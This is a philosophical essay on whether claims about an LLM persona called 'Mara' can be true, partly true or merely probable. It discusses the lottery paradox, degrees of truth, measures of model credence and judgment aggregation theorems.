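Work on legal proof includes a defense of the minimum rule. An American civil plaintiff must show that each element of a claim is more likely than not, for example that Dave was the culprit and that the culprit was negligent. The plaintiff doesn't have to show that the conjunction is more likely than not. If these two elements are independent and each has a probability of two-thirds, their conjunction has a probability of four-ninths, so the plaintiff wins even though the claim is probably false.

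Clermont (2023), in *Beliefs and Probabilities*, argues that the law is right because courts deal in beliefs, not probabilities. He defines the degree of belief in a claim as the extent to which the evidence has proved it. If the evidence proves to degree 0.4 that Dave was the culprit, it need not prove to degree 0.6 that he wasn't, since part of the belief can remain uncommitted. Clermont combines degrees of belief by the minimum rule, which gives a conjunction the same degree as its least proven part. If each claim passes the threshold, their conjunction does too, so conjunction closure holds. The author in the preface paradox can therefore believe the whole book and still bet that it contains a mistake. With ten independent statements at 90 per cent each, the chance of at least one error is 65 per cent, but Clermont treats this figure as betting odds, not as a belief.

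This is a theory of belief, and using it as a theory of truth would already be a stretch. Clermont also exempts lotteries, arguing that a ticket's chance of losing is a pure probability, so conjunction closure doesn't apply to it. His test is whether the uncertainty comes from missing or inconclusive evidence, or from randomness that would remain even if everything accessible were known. Mara's birthday is like a lottery by this test, because someone who knew the weight of every profile would have no evidence left to collect, and only the random draw would remain. A tester who has sampled just twenty profiles does lack evidence, but only about the weights.

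The minimum rule can also go wrong where Clermont wants to use it. Suppose a court knows that Ann, Ben or Carl broke a window, and each has a partial alibi. For each of them, the evidence proves innocence to degree 0.5 and guilt to degree 0.2, leaving 0.3 uncommitted. One threshold that Clermont allows requires only more belief than disbelief, so the court may believe that each of them is innocent. By the minimum rule, it then believes to degree 0.5 that all three are innocent, although it knows that one of them did it. This is a small version of the lottery paradox in which the uncertainty comes from weak evidence instead of a random draw.

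### Degrees as shares

A better approach considers every way of making a claim precise and measures the share on which the claim is true. David Lewis proposed this in the appendix to *General Semantics* (1970). For simplicity, he assumes that "cool" and "warm" are the only vague words and that a single boundary temperature separates them. Many boundaries are reasonable, so a lukewarm object is cool on some and warm on others. Lewis puts a measure on the boundaries, giving each set of them a size and the full set size 1. A sentence's degree of truth is the size of the set of boundaries on which it is true.

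The degree of a compound sentence then depends on which boundaries make its parts true, not just on how many do. Suppose an object is cool to degree 0.5 and warm to degree 0.5. "It is cool or it is cool" is true to degree 0.5, since repeating the sentence adds no boundaries. "It is cool or it is warm" is true to degree 1, because each boundary puts the object on one side or the other. Kamp built a similar theory for adjectives in 1975, using a probability measure over ways of completing a partly specified model.

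Mara's profiles can take the place of Lewis's boundaries, with their weights as the measure, and this gives the right result in both tests. No profile makes all 365 denials true, so their conjunction has degree 0. The three sentences about the boat are true in the same profiles, which have a total weight of 0.8, so their conjunction has degree 0.8.

Dorothy Edgington reached the same structure by a different route in *Vagueness by degrees* (1997). She assigns vague claims "verities", which she describes as degrees of closeness to clear truth. In Keefe's account of the theory, the key notion is conditional verity: the value that B would have if someone decided to count A as definitely true. Suppose Tim and Tek are both borderline tall, and Tim is slightly taller. Anyone who decides to count Tek as tall must count Tim as tall too, so "Tim is tall" has a verity of 1 given "Tek is tall". Deciding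 that Tim is tall doesn't quite settle the matter for Tek, whose verity given that decision is close to 1 but below it. The rule for conjunction is

verity(A and B) = verity(A) × verity(B given A).

"Tek is tall and Tim is not" then has a verity of 0, as it should. The minimum rule would give it about 0.5.

The rule also works step by step for Mara. The claim that she was not born on 1 January has a verity of 364/365. Given that claim, 364 days remain, so the claim that she was not born on 2 January has a verity of 363/364. The fractions continue to 1/2 for 30 December. The value for 31 December is 0 because no other day is left, and this makes the whole product 0. For the boat, the calculation is 0.8 × 1 × 1, because anyone who accepts one wording must accept the others.

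### How much truth an argument can lose

Edgington worried that paradoxes of this kind might make people afraid to reason at all. If thousands of nearly true premises can lead to a plain falsehood, perhaps only completely true premises are safe. Her answer adapts a theorem that Ernest Adams proved for probabilities in the 1960s. In a valid argument, the conclusion's shortfall from 1 is at most the sum of the premises' shortfalls:

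1 − v(C) ≤ (1 − v(A₁)) + … + (1 − v(Aₙ)).

When the degrees are shares of profiles, the proof is similar to the one for the lower bound on conjunctions. The conclusion can fail only in profiles where at least one premise fails, and the total weight of those profiles is at most the sum of the premises' shortfalls.

Suppose it is true to degree 0.98 that Mara was on duty every Christmas, and to degree 0.97 that if she was, she never spent one with her sister. The conclusion that she never spent one with her sister then has a degree of at least 0.95. Under the threshold rule without conjunction closure, two true premises did not guarantee a true conclusion. Here the premises guarantee a minimum degree for the conclusion, so a user can see how much could be lost in the inference. With ten premises at 0.9, the conclusion can have degree 0. For example, if all ten digits are equally probable as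 the last digit of Mara's telephone number, each statement ruling out one digit has degree 0.9, but the conclusion that the number has no last digit has degree 0.

Theories that calculate a compound's degree from the degrees of its parts have more trouble with arguments. Keefe discusses three definitions of validity that supporters of these theories have used. The first requires the conclusion to be at least as true as the least true premise. This rules out modus ponens, the step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". If A has degree 0.5 and B has degree 0.2, a common rule gives the conditional degree 0.7, and the conclusion is less true than either premise. The second requires only that fully true premises lead to fully true conclusions, so it doesn't cover premises of degree 0.98. The third, from Nicholas Smith, requires that premises above 0.5 never lead to a conclusion below 0.5. It keeps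 classical logic but allows two nearly true premises to support a conclusion barely more than half true.

Keefe is not persuaded by Edgington's theory either, at least for vagueness. Imagine a row of 4,000 men that starts with a man seven feet tall, with each man after him a hundredth of an inch shorter than the one before. For each man, the claim "if he is tall, so is the next man" has a verity close to 1, which seems to explain why people accept each of these claims. But people also accept the general claim that a hundredth of an inch never makes the difference between being tall and not being tall, which has a verity of 0 because every precise boundary falls somewhere in the row. So a vague claim can seem true without being nearly true. Keefe adds that people have no independent way to judge the verities of complex claims, whereas they can usually tell how confident they are.

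Neither complaint applies to Mara. The general claim that no day of the year is her birthday also has degree 0, but nobody finds it tempting. A tester can estimate the degree of any claim about her, however complex, by sampling profiles and counting how many make it true.

### Left-handed and tall

A persona passes these tests because its degrees are shares of samples, so they may not be degrees of truth at all. Suppose that Mara is completely left-handed in 97 per cent of her profiles and completely right-handed in the rest. It would be odd to conclude that she is left-handed to degree 0.97. That would describe a woman who does nearly everything with her left hand but uses scissors with her right.

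Whether a man who is 178 centimetres tall counts as "tall" depends on where the speaker draws the line, but his height stays the same. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science credits the mathematician Émile Borel with an early use of probability for vagueness, in 1907, based on variation in how different speakers apply a word. Borel's speakers could agree on the number of grains and disagree about whether it makes a heap. Mara's case is different because "left-handed" means the same in every profile, but she is left-handed in only some of them.

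Lewis uses his boundaries to define "cooler": x is cooler than y if x is cool on every boundary on which y is cool, and on some others. According to *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics*, Kamp's analysis of comparatives is conceptually identical. Suppose that Mara's cousin is left-handed in 60 per cent of the profiles, and that Mara is left-handed in all of those and in another 37 per cent. The same definition, with profiles in place of boundaries, makes Mara more left-handed than her cousin, although she is only left-handed in more profiles.

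The figure of 0.97 is closer to a measure of how typical left-handedness is among versions of Mara. *Vagueness and linguistics* warns against confusing typicality with membership. A penguin is a much less typical bird than a robin, but it is just as much a bird. Similarly, a right-handed Mara is unusual but still fully right-handed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts doubt that comes from limited tests for obesity with doubt that comes from the concept of obesity itself. Mara's case fits neither description, because there is no fact about which hand she really uses. Neither better tests nor a sharper definition of "left-handed" would settle the question.

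A supporter could accept all this and drop the claim that Mara is left-handed to a degree. On the revised view, "Mara is left-handed" is true to degree 0.97 because she is incomplete and 97 per cent of the ways of completing her make it true. Fine compares vagueness to an unfinished picture with notes in the margin on how to finish it, a comparison that suits Mara better than it suits a man of 178 centimetres. This reply is coherent, but it makes the sentence partly true without Mara being partly left-handed, whereas a sentence about tallness is partly true because somebody is partly tall.

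The same degree can also describe very different characters. Suppose that in one version of the game Mara is of borderline height in every profile, and half of the reasonable boundaries make her tall. In another version she is very short in half of the profiles and very tall in the other half. If the measure covers both profiles and boundaries, "Mara is tall" has degree 0.5 in both versions. The full distribution differs between them, because "Mara is of middling height" has degree 1 in the first version and degree 0 in the second.

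### Speaking without a number

People who describe a character usually have to either state a detail or leave it out. An illustrator must put Mara's pen in one hand or the other, and a writer must decide whether the handbook will say that she is left-handed. A degree of truth of 0.97 doesn't settle either question until somebody decides what degree is high enough.

In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, Lewis accepts such a cut-off but makes it depend on the conversation. "France is hexagonal" is true enough for a casual description but not for a careful one. If someone says that Italy is boot-shaped and nobody objects, the standards fall so that the remark counts as true enough, and France may then count as hexagonal. Someone who points out how Italy differs from a boot raises the standards again. Lewis observes that standards rise more easily than they fall.

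This flexibility helps somewhat in Mara's case. By the time a speaker has denied one day after another and reached November, a listener may demand more than 0.997, and then the speaker can't properly assert any of the denials. But at any one moment the standard is below 1, and a large enough set of alternatives produces a lottery case at that standard. If 0.95 is enough for the handbook, the writer may assert each of Mara's 100 independent traits but not the whole list, which has a degree of truth of 0.048.

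Degrees of truth move the problem from truth to assertion, where it does less harm. Statements that are each fit to assert may not be fit to assert together, but the truths about Mara no longer conflict, because none of the denials is fully true. However, giving the writer probabilities and a standard for assertion provides the same benefit without degrees of truth.

### Probabilities under another name

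On Lewis's approach, the degree of truth of a claim about Mara always equals its profile probability, because both are calculated by adding the same weights for the same profiles. A critic can fairly ask what is gained by calling the result a degree of truth rather than a probability.

The question is easier to answer for vague words. No one draws a boundary for "tall" at random, so a share of boundaries is not the chance of anything happening. Decock and Douven (2017) point out that Edgington's theory doesn't say what verities derive from or why they should behave like probabilities, and they try to fill this gap by deriving verities from the way concepts relate to each other. Mara's numbers leave no such gap, because they are the probabilities of what the model will generate, and they already serve as forecasts of her answers.

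Edgington is also more cautious than a supporter of degrees of truth for personas would have to be, because she denies that verities are new truth values. *Verities and truth-values* argues, however, that her reasons depend on a particular, non-semantic conception of truth. Keefe objects that if truth isn't what is gradually lost over a long argument, it is hard to see why the conclusion ends up false.

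A supporter can reply that the remaining 3 per cent describes Mara herself, not an observer's ignorance of a settled fact, as it would with a real neighbour. This seems right, but it is a reason to say that Mara has a distribution, not that the distribution makes any claim partly true. Even the statement that 97 per cent of her profiles are left-handed is either true or false.

### Whether the lottery argument requires degrees

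Degrees of truth avoid the birthday derivation. They replace the threshold rule but keep the other three premises: contradictions have degree 0, the probability axioms hold, and conjunction closure holds for claims that are fully true. The fully true claims are exactly those the unanimity rule accepts, so it is still not fully true that Mara kept a lighthouse. The theory adds a scale for claims that fall short of full truth, and the lighthouse claim's degree is very close to the top of it.

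The lottery argument doesn't require anyone to read that scale as a scale of truth. It shows that a probability below 1 can't be enough for truth if conjunction closure and consistency both hold, but it doesn't settle what a probability of 0.997 amounts to. Someone who says that each denial is very probable but neither true nor false avoids the contradiction just as well. The argument does constrain people who want degrees of truth for other reasons, because they can't calculate the degree of a conjunction from the degrees of its parts. If they use shares of profiles instead, their degrees are the same probabilities that the threshold rule started from.

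## Probabilities without truths

If the degrees of truth of claims about Mara are only her profile probabilities renamed, it is simpler to stop calling claims true or false wherever she is unsettled. On this view, Mara was born on 9 March with probability 1/365 and can swim with probability 0.90, and there is no further question of whether either claim is true of her. The birthday derivation then stops at its second line, because no rule makes a denial true on the grounds that its probability is 364/365.

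### Belief without acceptance

The view has a precedent in the theory of belief. Most philosophers who write about the lottery assume that people accept some statements outright, and they ask how probable a statement must be to be accepted. Richard Jeffrey thought that degrees of belief were enough without acceptance. His *Bayesianism with a Human Face* borrows an example in which a listener hears a recording of Shakespeare. She knows that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud and thinks the two about equally likely. When she hears the voice, her confidence that it is Gielgud rises to about 0.9. She could not say what in the voice convinced her, so she has not come to accept any new sentence.

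Her other opinions still change in an orderly way. Suppose her confidence that Olivier loved the actress Vivien Leigh is 0.9, and her confidence that Gielgud did is 0.1. Before the recording starts, her confidence that the reader loved Leigh is 0.5. Afterwards it is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

David Christensen's book *Putting Logic in its Place* (2004) applies a similar idea to the lottery and preface paradoxes. He argues that rational outright beliefs need not be consistent or closed under deduction, and that logic instead governs degrees of confidence, through the probability axioms. The author in the preface paradox can be very confident of each statement in his book and much less confident that they are all true, without any conflict between his degrees of confidence.

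Jeffrey also allows gaps in a state of belief. Someone with definite probabilities for A and for B may leave the probability of "A and B" open within the bounds on conjunctions. He represents such a state by a set of probability functions. A supporter could apply this idea to Mara, whose weights depend on the questionnaire, by keeping one distribution for each reasonable way of asking the questions. The probability that she can swim might then range from 0.88 to 0.92. But the order of the questions could move the probability of a particular birthday from 0 to 1, a range too wide to be of any use to a user.

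### Whose confidence it is

Jeffrey's listener has a degree of confidence about a recording that somebody has already made. In Mara's case it is less clear who is supposed to be confident.

If the probability is an observer's degree of confidence, it can vary while Mara stays the same. A tester who has sampled twenty profiles and one who has sampled ten thousand will have different degrees of confidence about her birthday.

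Most people are sure of their own birthdays, and Mara will be too in nearly every profile. Spreading her birthday evenly over the year therefore gives 365 versions of Mara, each almost certain of her date, so the probability of 1/365 is not Mara's own confidence. How sure she is of something is another detail that each profile specifies.

The remaining candidate is the model.

### The Minimal Assent Connection

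A language model gives probabilities to tokens, whereas a credence belongs to a proposition, which is roughly what a whole sentence says. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, connect the two by asking how likely the model is to agree. They call this the Minimal Assent Connection. Their first attempt sets the model's credence in a proposition p equal to the probability of one word:

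cr(p) = P(Yes | Is it the case that p?)

This is too low, because a model can also agree by saying "yeah", "indeed" or "I couldn't agree more". They therefore add up the probabilities of all the replies in a set AS of assent sequences:

as(p) = Σ P(s | Is it the case that p?), for all s in AS

The result is still too low, since some of the probability goes to replies that avoid the question, for instance by saying that an AI can't address such matters. So they define ds(p) in the same way for a set of dissent sequences, such as "no" and "never", and take the share of assent among the replies that do either:

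cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose a user asks whether Mara can swim, and the probabilities are 0.50 for "yes", 0.13 for other ways of agreeing, 0.05 for "no", 0.02 for other ways of disagreeing, and 0.30 for everything else.

| Method | Calculation | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" alone | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All assent | 0.50 + 0.13 | 0.63 |
| Assent as a share of assent and dissent | 0.63 / 0.70 | 0.90 |
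| Approximation with "yes" and "no" only | 0.50 / 0.55 | 0.91 |

Hofweber and colleagues think the approximation in the last row may be good enough in practice, though how close it comes for a given model is an empirical question.

The definition allows credences to be incoherent. A rational model would assent to "not p" exactly as strongly as it dissents from p, but Hofweber and colleagues allow that a model can fail this standard and still have credences. Models often answer separate questions incoherently, so credences defined this way will often be incoherent too, unlike profile probabilities.

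They also limit the account to what they call revealed belief. If a model has learned to lie, its answers no longer show what it believes, and the formula can't be used to tell lies from sincere answers. This limit matters more for a persona, because a character may lie as part of the role. If Mara is 72 in her profile but vain about her age, a model that plays her well may give a high probability to "yes" as the answer to "Are you 62?"

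### Doubts about measured credences

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, treat credences as mental states that help to cause behaviour, in models as in people. They find it plausible that language models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive. They also doubt that current methods would measure them. A model's stated confidence is randomly sampled from several it might have stated. The spread of its answers over many runs depends on the temperature and on any cut-off for improbable tokens, both of which the user sets. They suggest that a temperature of 1 with no cut-off would avoid this distortion, but they still see no explanation of why the spread of answers should reveal the model's confidence.

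They discuss a formula of the same form as the Minimal Assent Connection and argue that it fails. The formula counts "yes" and "no" because these words express attitudes to the claim, and leaves out irrelevant words such as "triangle". But it also leaves out "probably", "perhaps" and "unsure", which express attitudes too. Even if these words were included, it is not obvious how to combine, say, a 70 per cent probability of "yes" with a 12 per cent probability of "probably".

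Hofweber and colleagues leave such replies out so that they can ask whether a model that says "I am certain" has a credence to match. That question would be partly circular if the phrase helped to determine the credence. This is reasonable for "I am certain that p", which contains a plain assent. It is less convincing for a model that says "I'm not sure" with probability 0.90, "yes" with 0.09 and "no" with 0.01, because the formula gives that model a credence of 0.9.

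Unsettled facts about a persona make the problem worse. If someone asks a well-informed model, from outside the role, whether Mara was born on 9 March, it might answer "The description doesn't give her birthday" 98 per cent of the time and "no" otherwise. The formula discards the first, accurate reply and gives a credence of 0. It would do the same for every other day of the year.

Keeling and Street add that two wordings of the same question can get different probabilities, so tying the formula to one wording is arbitrary. The fixed phrase "Is it the case that" makes the definition precise but does not answer this objection.

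Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look inside the network instead. They ask when an internal state deserves to count as a belief, and propose four conditions, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the state marks mostly true claims as true, on subjects where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: it respects logic and probability, and doesn't change with the wording.
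- Uniformity: it works the same way across subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it in producing its output.

Testing for accuracy requires a known answer, which Mara's birthday lacks, but testing for coherence does not. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's confidence that it is even and its confidence that it is odd should add up to 1. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that many things other than belief are coherent, including a record of what is true in some other possible world. A complete profile of Mara describes something like such a world, so an internal state that tracked one profile would pass the coherence test without being a belief about anything real.

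The accuracy condition is also easy to pass for the wrong reasons. Herrmann and Levinstein recall their earlier tests of a probe, a small separate model that reads a language model's internal state. The probe scored over 80 per cent on common facts but between 40 and 60 per cent once the test included negated sentences, so it hadn't found a general marker of truth.

### Nothing to be confident about

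Better measurements would not remove a more basic objection, which applies to anyone's credence about Mara's birthday:

1. To have a credence in a claim is to be confident, to some degree, that things are as the claim says.
2. If someone knows that nothing settles a matter, she can't sensibly be partly confident about it.
3. Before anyone asks, nothing settles whether Mara was born on 9 March.
4. So someone who knows how personas work can't sensibly have a credence of 1/365 that Mara was born on 9 March.

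The first premise is close to a definition. The third is part of the view itself, which denies that there are further truths about Mara where she is unsettled. A supporter of the view therefore has to reject the second.

One reason to accept it comes from an argument by James Joyce, which Hofweber and colleagues use to show that some models ought to have coherent credences. Joyce measures the inaccuracy of credences by the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between the credence in each claim and its truth value (1 for true, 0 for false). Suppose a man has a credence of 0.5 that his neighbour has a sister and 0.7 that she hasn't. If she has one, his score is 0.25 + 0.49 = 0.74, and if not, it is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. Credences of 0.4 and 0.6 would have scored 0.72 or 0.32, which is better in both cases. Joyce proved that incoherent credences can always be improved in this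 way.

The argument works because the neighbour either has a sister or doesn't. If nothing settles whether Mara has one, there is no truth value to put into the formula. A supporter could instead score the credences against each of Mara's profiles, and the coherent pair would again do better every time, but that score would measure only how well the credences predict profiles.

Hofweber and colleagues also hold that a false belief is defective, but imagining something false is not. Someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant has made no mistake. They conclude that a model trained only to predict text may have no beliefs, and that later training for truthfulness can give it beliefs. Such training can't make a model's choice of birthday for Mara true or false, so the choice looks more like imagining than believing.

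Perhaps a well-informed observer should be certain that Mara has a birthday but, for each date, have no confidence that it is her birthday and none that it isn't. These attitudes seem sensible, but they aren't probabilities, because 365 zeros don't add up to 1. A supporter could instead match confidence to degrees of truth, as with Edgington's verities, but this brings back the partial truths that the view was meant to avoid.

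### What the next sample will say

The second premise is too strong. Perhaps nothing yet settles how a coin will land tomorrow, but a credence of one half in heads is still sensible because the toss will settle it. A supporter can say the same about Mara. The model will produce a reply, which is a real event, and an observer can have a credence of 1/365 that it will contain 9 March.

This credence is legitimate, but it is about a reply. Williamson (2020), in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, shows why this matters with the example of Lottie, who has one ticket in a fair lottery of 10,000. She believes that its chance of losing is 0.9999 and bets accordingly, but cautiously forms no belief about whether it will lose. The ticket wins. Williamson argues that Lottie was not mistaken about anything, so her belief about the chance can't have been a belief that the ticket would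 lose.

In Mara's case, predicting a reply also differs from knowing about the woman it describes. If she is vain about her age, a good forecaster expects her to say 62, whatever her profile contains. If an engineer sets the temperature to zero, the forecaster can become almost certain which birthday she will give, although nobody has learned anything about a lighthouse keeper. If the user never asks about her birthday, there will be no reply about it.

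A better version of the reply compares Mara to the heroine of a novel that is still being published in instalments. Readers can be 30 per cent confident that she will marry, and their confidence is about her rather than the printed text. The next instalment will make it true or false. Similarly, an observer can be 1/365 confident that Mara will turn out to have been born on 9 March. But the novel has only one next instalment, while any number of users can start from Mara's four lines and receive different dates. The credence therefore has to be about what will become true of Mara in one particular conversation, not about what she is like before that conversation reaches her date of birth.

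The view is safer if its defenders treat the probabilities as weights that the model assigns to possible versions of Mara, rather than as credences. They can then state truths about the weights, just as Lottie has an outright belief about a chance, without making any claim about which version is the real one.

### Working without outright claims

A full description of Mara in weights would be very long, because a hundred yes-or-no traits can combine in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, more than 10³⁰, and each combination needs its own weight. Listing one probability per trait is much shorter, but leaves open whether any version of Mara has all the traits. In practice, an illustrator will draw the pen in her left hand. Williamson points out that people often rely on a claim without believing it, as engineers rely on Newtonian mechanics while knowing that it is strictly false. The illustrator can likewise treat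 left-handedness as a working assumption, but the published drawing will show a left-handed woman without showing how probable that trait is.

Reasoning from a supposition still works surprisingly well. Supposing that Mara has a sister means keeping only the profiles in which she has one. In the earlier table, those profiles have a total weight of 0.60, and the ones in which she can also swim have a weight of 0.55, so the probability that she can swim rises from 0.90 to about 0.92. Jeffrey doubted that people can usually update their beliefs this way, because what they learn through their senses does not come as sentences. A model's context does consist of sentences, so this difficulty hardly arises for anything Mara has said. But writing "Mara has a sister" into the prompt may have a different effect from supposing it, because mentioning a sister also suggests that she matters to the story.

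The separate probabilities of the premises only set limits on the probability of the conclusion, as was the case with degrees of truth. If "Mara trained in Orkney or Shetland" and "Mara didn't train in Orkney" each have a probability of 0.8, then by Williamson's calculation the probability that she trained in Shetland can be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8.

The most serious loss concerns what a persona has already said. Suppose Mara gives her birthday as 9 March and, a hundred replies later, as 2 November. If there are only probabilities, the second date is just an unlikely sample. To call it a mistake, a user has to say that her birthday was 9 March, not just that it very probably was. The vending machine business's customer likewise took the Claude model's promise of delivery in person as a commitment. A 90 per cent chance of delivery would have been a forecast, which can't be broken the way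 a promise can.

### Keeping the settled facts

In both cases, the text already contains an answer, so a mixed view would keep truth for what is settled about a persona and use probabilities for everything else.

It needs a test of what is settled, and a probability of 1 is the obvious candidate. *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness* examines a similar view about people, that believing something means having a credence of 1 in it, or being certain of it. For Mara, a probability-1 test leads back to the unanimity rule, under which almost nothing about her is settled.

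Williamson also argues that a probability of 1 is the wrong test in principle. If someone tosses a fair coin infinitely many times, each possible sequence has probability 0, yet one of them will occur. A person who ruled out everything with probability 0 would rule out every possible result. Mara's case doesn't raise this problem, because a model's replies are finite, but the coin example still supports distinguishing what is settled from what merely has the highest possible probability.

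The mixed view does better if the text settles facts directly. Then it is true that Mara kept a lighthouse because it is in her prompt, however probable or improbable it is. None of the 365 birthday denials is true before she answers, so the lottery paradox does not arise, and she contradicts nothing by saying 9 March. If she later says November, the user can call that a mistake. Conjunction closure holds for the settled facts as long as the text is consistent. If the studio puts its 100 traits into her prompt, the whole description is true of her, even if only one sampled profile in 21 fits it. The other profiles are then faulty performances of Mara.

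The probabilities now only have to forecast what the model will write about matters the text leaves open. They can do this without describing the persona, committing it to anything, or being anyone's credence about a hidden fact.

The mixed view still has to account for the unwritten claims that made the threshold rule attractive, such as that Mara has seen a storm at sea or that she had parents. If only the wording of her prompt and her replies is settled, neither claim is true of her, and the claim about the storm merely has a probability of 0.99. If the four lines settle more than they state, the mixed view needs a way to tell what else they settle, and using the probabilities to do this would mean choosing a threshold again.

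## Judging whole profiles instead of single claims

A fixed threshold isn't the only way to get truths about Mara from her probabilities. The birthday denials seem to be an unusual kind of claim, so a supporter of the threshold rule might keep it and make an exception for them. This would protect conjunction closure if the exception removed the denials and kept ordinary claims, such as that Mara has seen a storm.

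### Exceptions for lottery claims

*Generalizing the Lottery Paradox* (Douven and Williamson 2006) examines several proposals of this form about belief. Under one, from John Pollock, a highly probable claim is acceptable unless it belongs to a minimally inconsistent set of highly probable claims, which is an inconsistent set that would become consistent if any one member were dropped. Given that Mara has a birthday, the 365 denials form such a set, so none of them would be true of her.

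But the exception also removes the claim that Mara has seen a storm. For each day of the year, take the claim "Either Mara has never seen a storm, or she was not born on that day". Each of these 365 claims is at least as probable as the matching birthday denial, so each has a probability of at least 0.997. If Mara has never seen a storm, they are all true. If she has, together they rule out every birthday. Adding the claim that she has seen a storm therefore makes the set inconsistent, so that claim belongs to a minimally inconsistent set of highly probable claims. The same construction works for any other claim that is above the threshold but short of certain, so Pollock's exception leaves only claims that are certain. Douven and Williamson show that two similar proposals, one of them Douven's own, fail in the same way.

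A narrower exception might apply only when every two claims in the set make each other less probable, as two birthday denials do. It wouldn't apply to the storm, but it also wouldn't apply to the preface case, where it is needed. The studio's 100 traits are independent, so no two of them make each other less probable, and conjunction closure again produces a contradiction.

### Swapping profiles

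Better exceptions of this kind won't help, because a theorem by Douven and Williamson covers them all. They call a property of claims structural if every relabelling of the profiles that preserves logical relations and probabilities also preserves that property. Having a probability of 0.97 and belonging to a minimally inconsistent set are structural properties, but being about the weather is not. Any rule that uses only logic and probability, however complicated, relies on structural properties.

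The theorem assumes a finite number of equally probable profiles. Suppose that some structural property is enough to make a claim true, and that any conjunction of true claims is also true. If even one claim with a probability below 1 has the property, then a contradiction is true.

The proof works by swapping profiles. In an example with 1,000 profiles, Mara has seen a storm in 990, including profile 1 but not profile 1,000. A second claim holds in the same profiles as the storm claim, except that it holds in profile 1,000 and fails in profile 1. It also holds in 990 profiles, and it has the same structural properties because it differs from the storm claim only by a relabelling. If the storm claim is true because of such a property, the second claim is true too. Repeating the swap for each of the other 989 profiles where Mara has seen a storm gives a true claim that fails in that profile.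 The storm claim itself fails in the remaining 10. Each of the 1,000 profiles therefore has a true claim that fails in it, so the conjunction of all these claims holds in none of them.

Restricting conjunction closure to claims that can hold together prevents the contradiction, but Douven and Williamson show that it allows a result nearly as bad. Each swapped claim added to the conjunction rules out at most one profile, so just before the conjunction becomes impossible, it holds in exactly one. The restricted rule then makes that conjunction true of Mara, even though its probability is 0.001.

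The swapped claims are artificial. Nobody would ordinarily say, "Mara has seen a storm unless she is the woman in profile 1." The theorem would not apply to a rule that distinguished natural claims from artificial ones, but such a rule would have to use something besides logic and probability. Douven and Williamson leave this possibility open and mention similarity and knowledge as notions that might help, but they offer no such rule.

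*The Lottery Paradox Generalized?*, a reply to their paper, argues that the theorem shows less than they claim. It treats the result as a description of the claims that nobody should accept, namely the lottery propositions of a lottery with equal chances. A supporter could similarly say that if every version of Mara is equally probable, nothing uncertain should count as true of her. This is consistent, but it means that the claim about the storm doesn't count as true of her, even though it holds in 990 of the 1,000 profiles.

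Real profiles don't have exactly equal weights, but Douven and Williamson extend the result to nearly even distributions. If equally probable profiles together have 99.9 per cent of the weight, a structural rule that makes even one claim with a probability below 0.999 true must also make true some claim with a probability of at most 0.001. When the weights differ more widely, fewer swaps preserve the probabilities, so the theorem constrains such rules less.

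### Samples as voters

A supporter could also work with a finite number of samples and treat each one as a vote. The votes have equal weight whatever the distribution behind them. Suppose the model fills in three questionnaires about Mara:

| Sample | Has a sister | Can swim | Has a sister and can swim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

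The majority verdicts are jointly inconsistent, even though each sample is consistent. *The Discursive Dilemma as a Lottery Paradox* (Romeijn and Douven, 2006) gives an example with the same pattern, in which a three-member parliament votes on policy statements. A "discursive dilemma" is this kind of conflict between a group's majority opinions.

Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the conflict is not peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem concerns two or more voters and a set of questions that includes at least two independent claims, their conjunction and the negations of all three. No voting rule can meet all of these conditions:

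- It gives a result for every combination of complete and consistent individual opinions.
- It counts all voters equally.
- Its result for a claim depends only on the votes on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.
- Its results are complete, consistent and closed under deduction.

Completeness, the requirement that the group accept either the claim or its negation on every question, is wrong for a persona, since an account of Mara should leave some questions open. Later theorems, by Peter Gärdenfors and others, replace it with the requirement that the group accept whatever all its members accept, and assume a sufficiently rich set of questions. The rules that remain are oligarchies, in which a claim passes if and only if every member of some fixed group votes for it. If all voters count equally, that group has to include everybody, so the only remaining rule is unanimity.

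A short argument shows why this happens for Mara. Suppose a rule counts all samples equally, decides each claim by the votes on that claim alone, and makes true any claim that holds in every sample. Suppose also that k of the n samples, with k less than n, are enough to make "Mara has seen a storm" true. Now imagine that k samples contain the storm, one sample without the storm puts Mara in cottage 1, and every other sample puts her somewhere else. In every sample, if she has seen a storm, she doesn't live in cottage 1. The rule makes both this conditional and the storm claim true, so by deductive closure it is true that she doesn't live in cottage 1. That claim has n − 1 votes, and since only the number of votes matters, n − 1 votes must always be enough for it. The same goes for cottages 2 to n.

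If the n samples now put Mara in n different cottages, each cottage has n − 1 votes against it, so for each cottage it is true that she doesn't live there. But all the samples agree that she lives in one of them. The argument needs a question with at least n possible answers, each of which can appear in a sample with or without the storm. Combinations of a few details easily provide that many. The argument also covers rules with a different threshold for every claim, because it doesn't depend on the storm and the cottages needing the same number of votes.

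Dietrich and List (2018), in *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs*, extend this kind of result from votes to probabilities. They show that, except in limiting cases, no rule for turning degrees of belief into outright beliefs satisfies four plausible conditions. They derive this directly from a version of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting.

In a journal article with the same title as their talk, Douven and Romeijn (2007) argue in the other direction, using work on the lottery paradox to prove a variation on List and Pettit's theorem. The variation places different conditions on the questions and the votes, but it also covers rules whose result for one claim depends on votes about others. A rule that doesn't judge each claim in isolation can therefore still fail, depending on how it uses the rest of the distribution.

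### A core of profiles

Some philosophers have proposed rules that take advantage of uneven weights. These rules select a group of profiles, called the core, and count a claim as true if and only if it holds in every profile in the core.

Conjunction closure and consistency then follow, because if two claims each hold in every profile in the core, so does their conjunction, and a contradiction holds in no profile. The hard part is choosing the core. If it contains every profile, the result is the unanimity rule.

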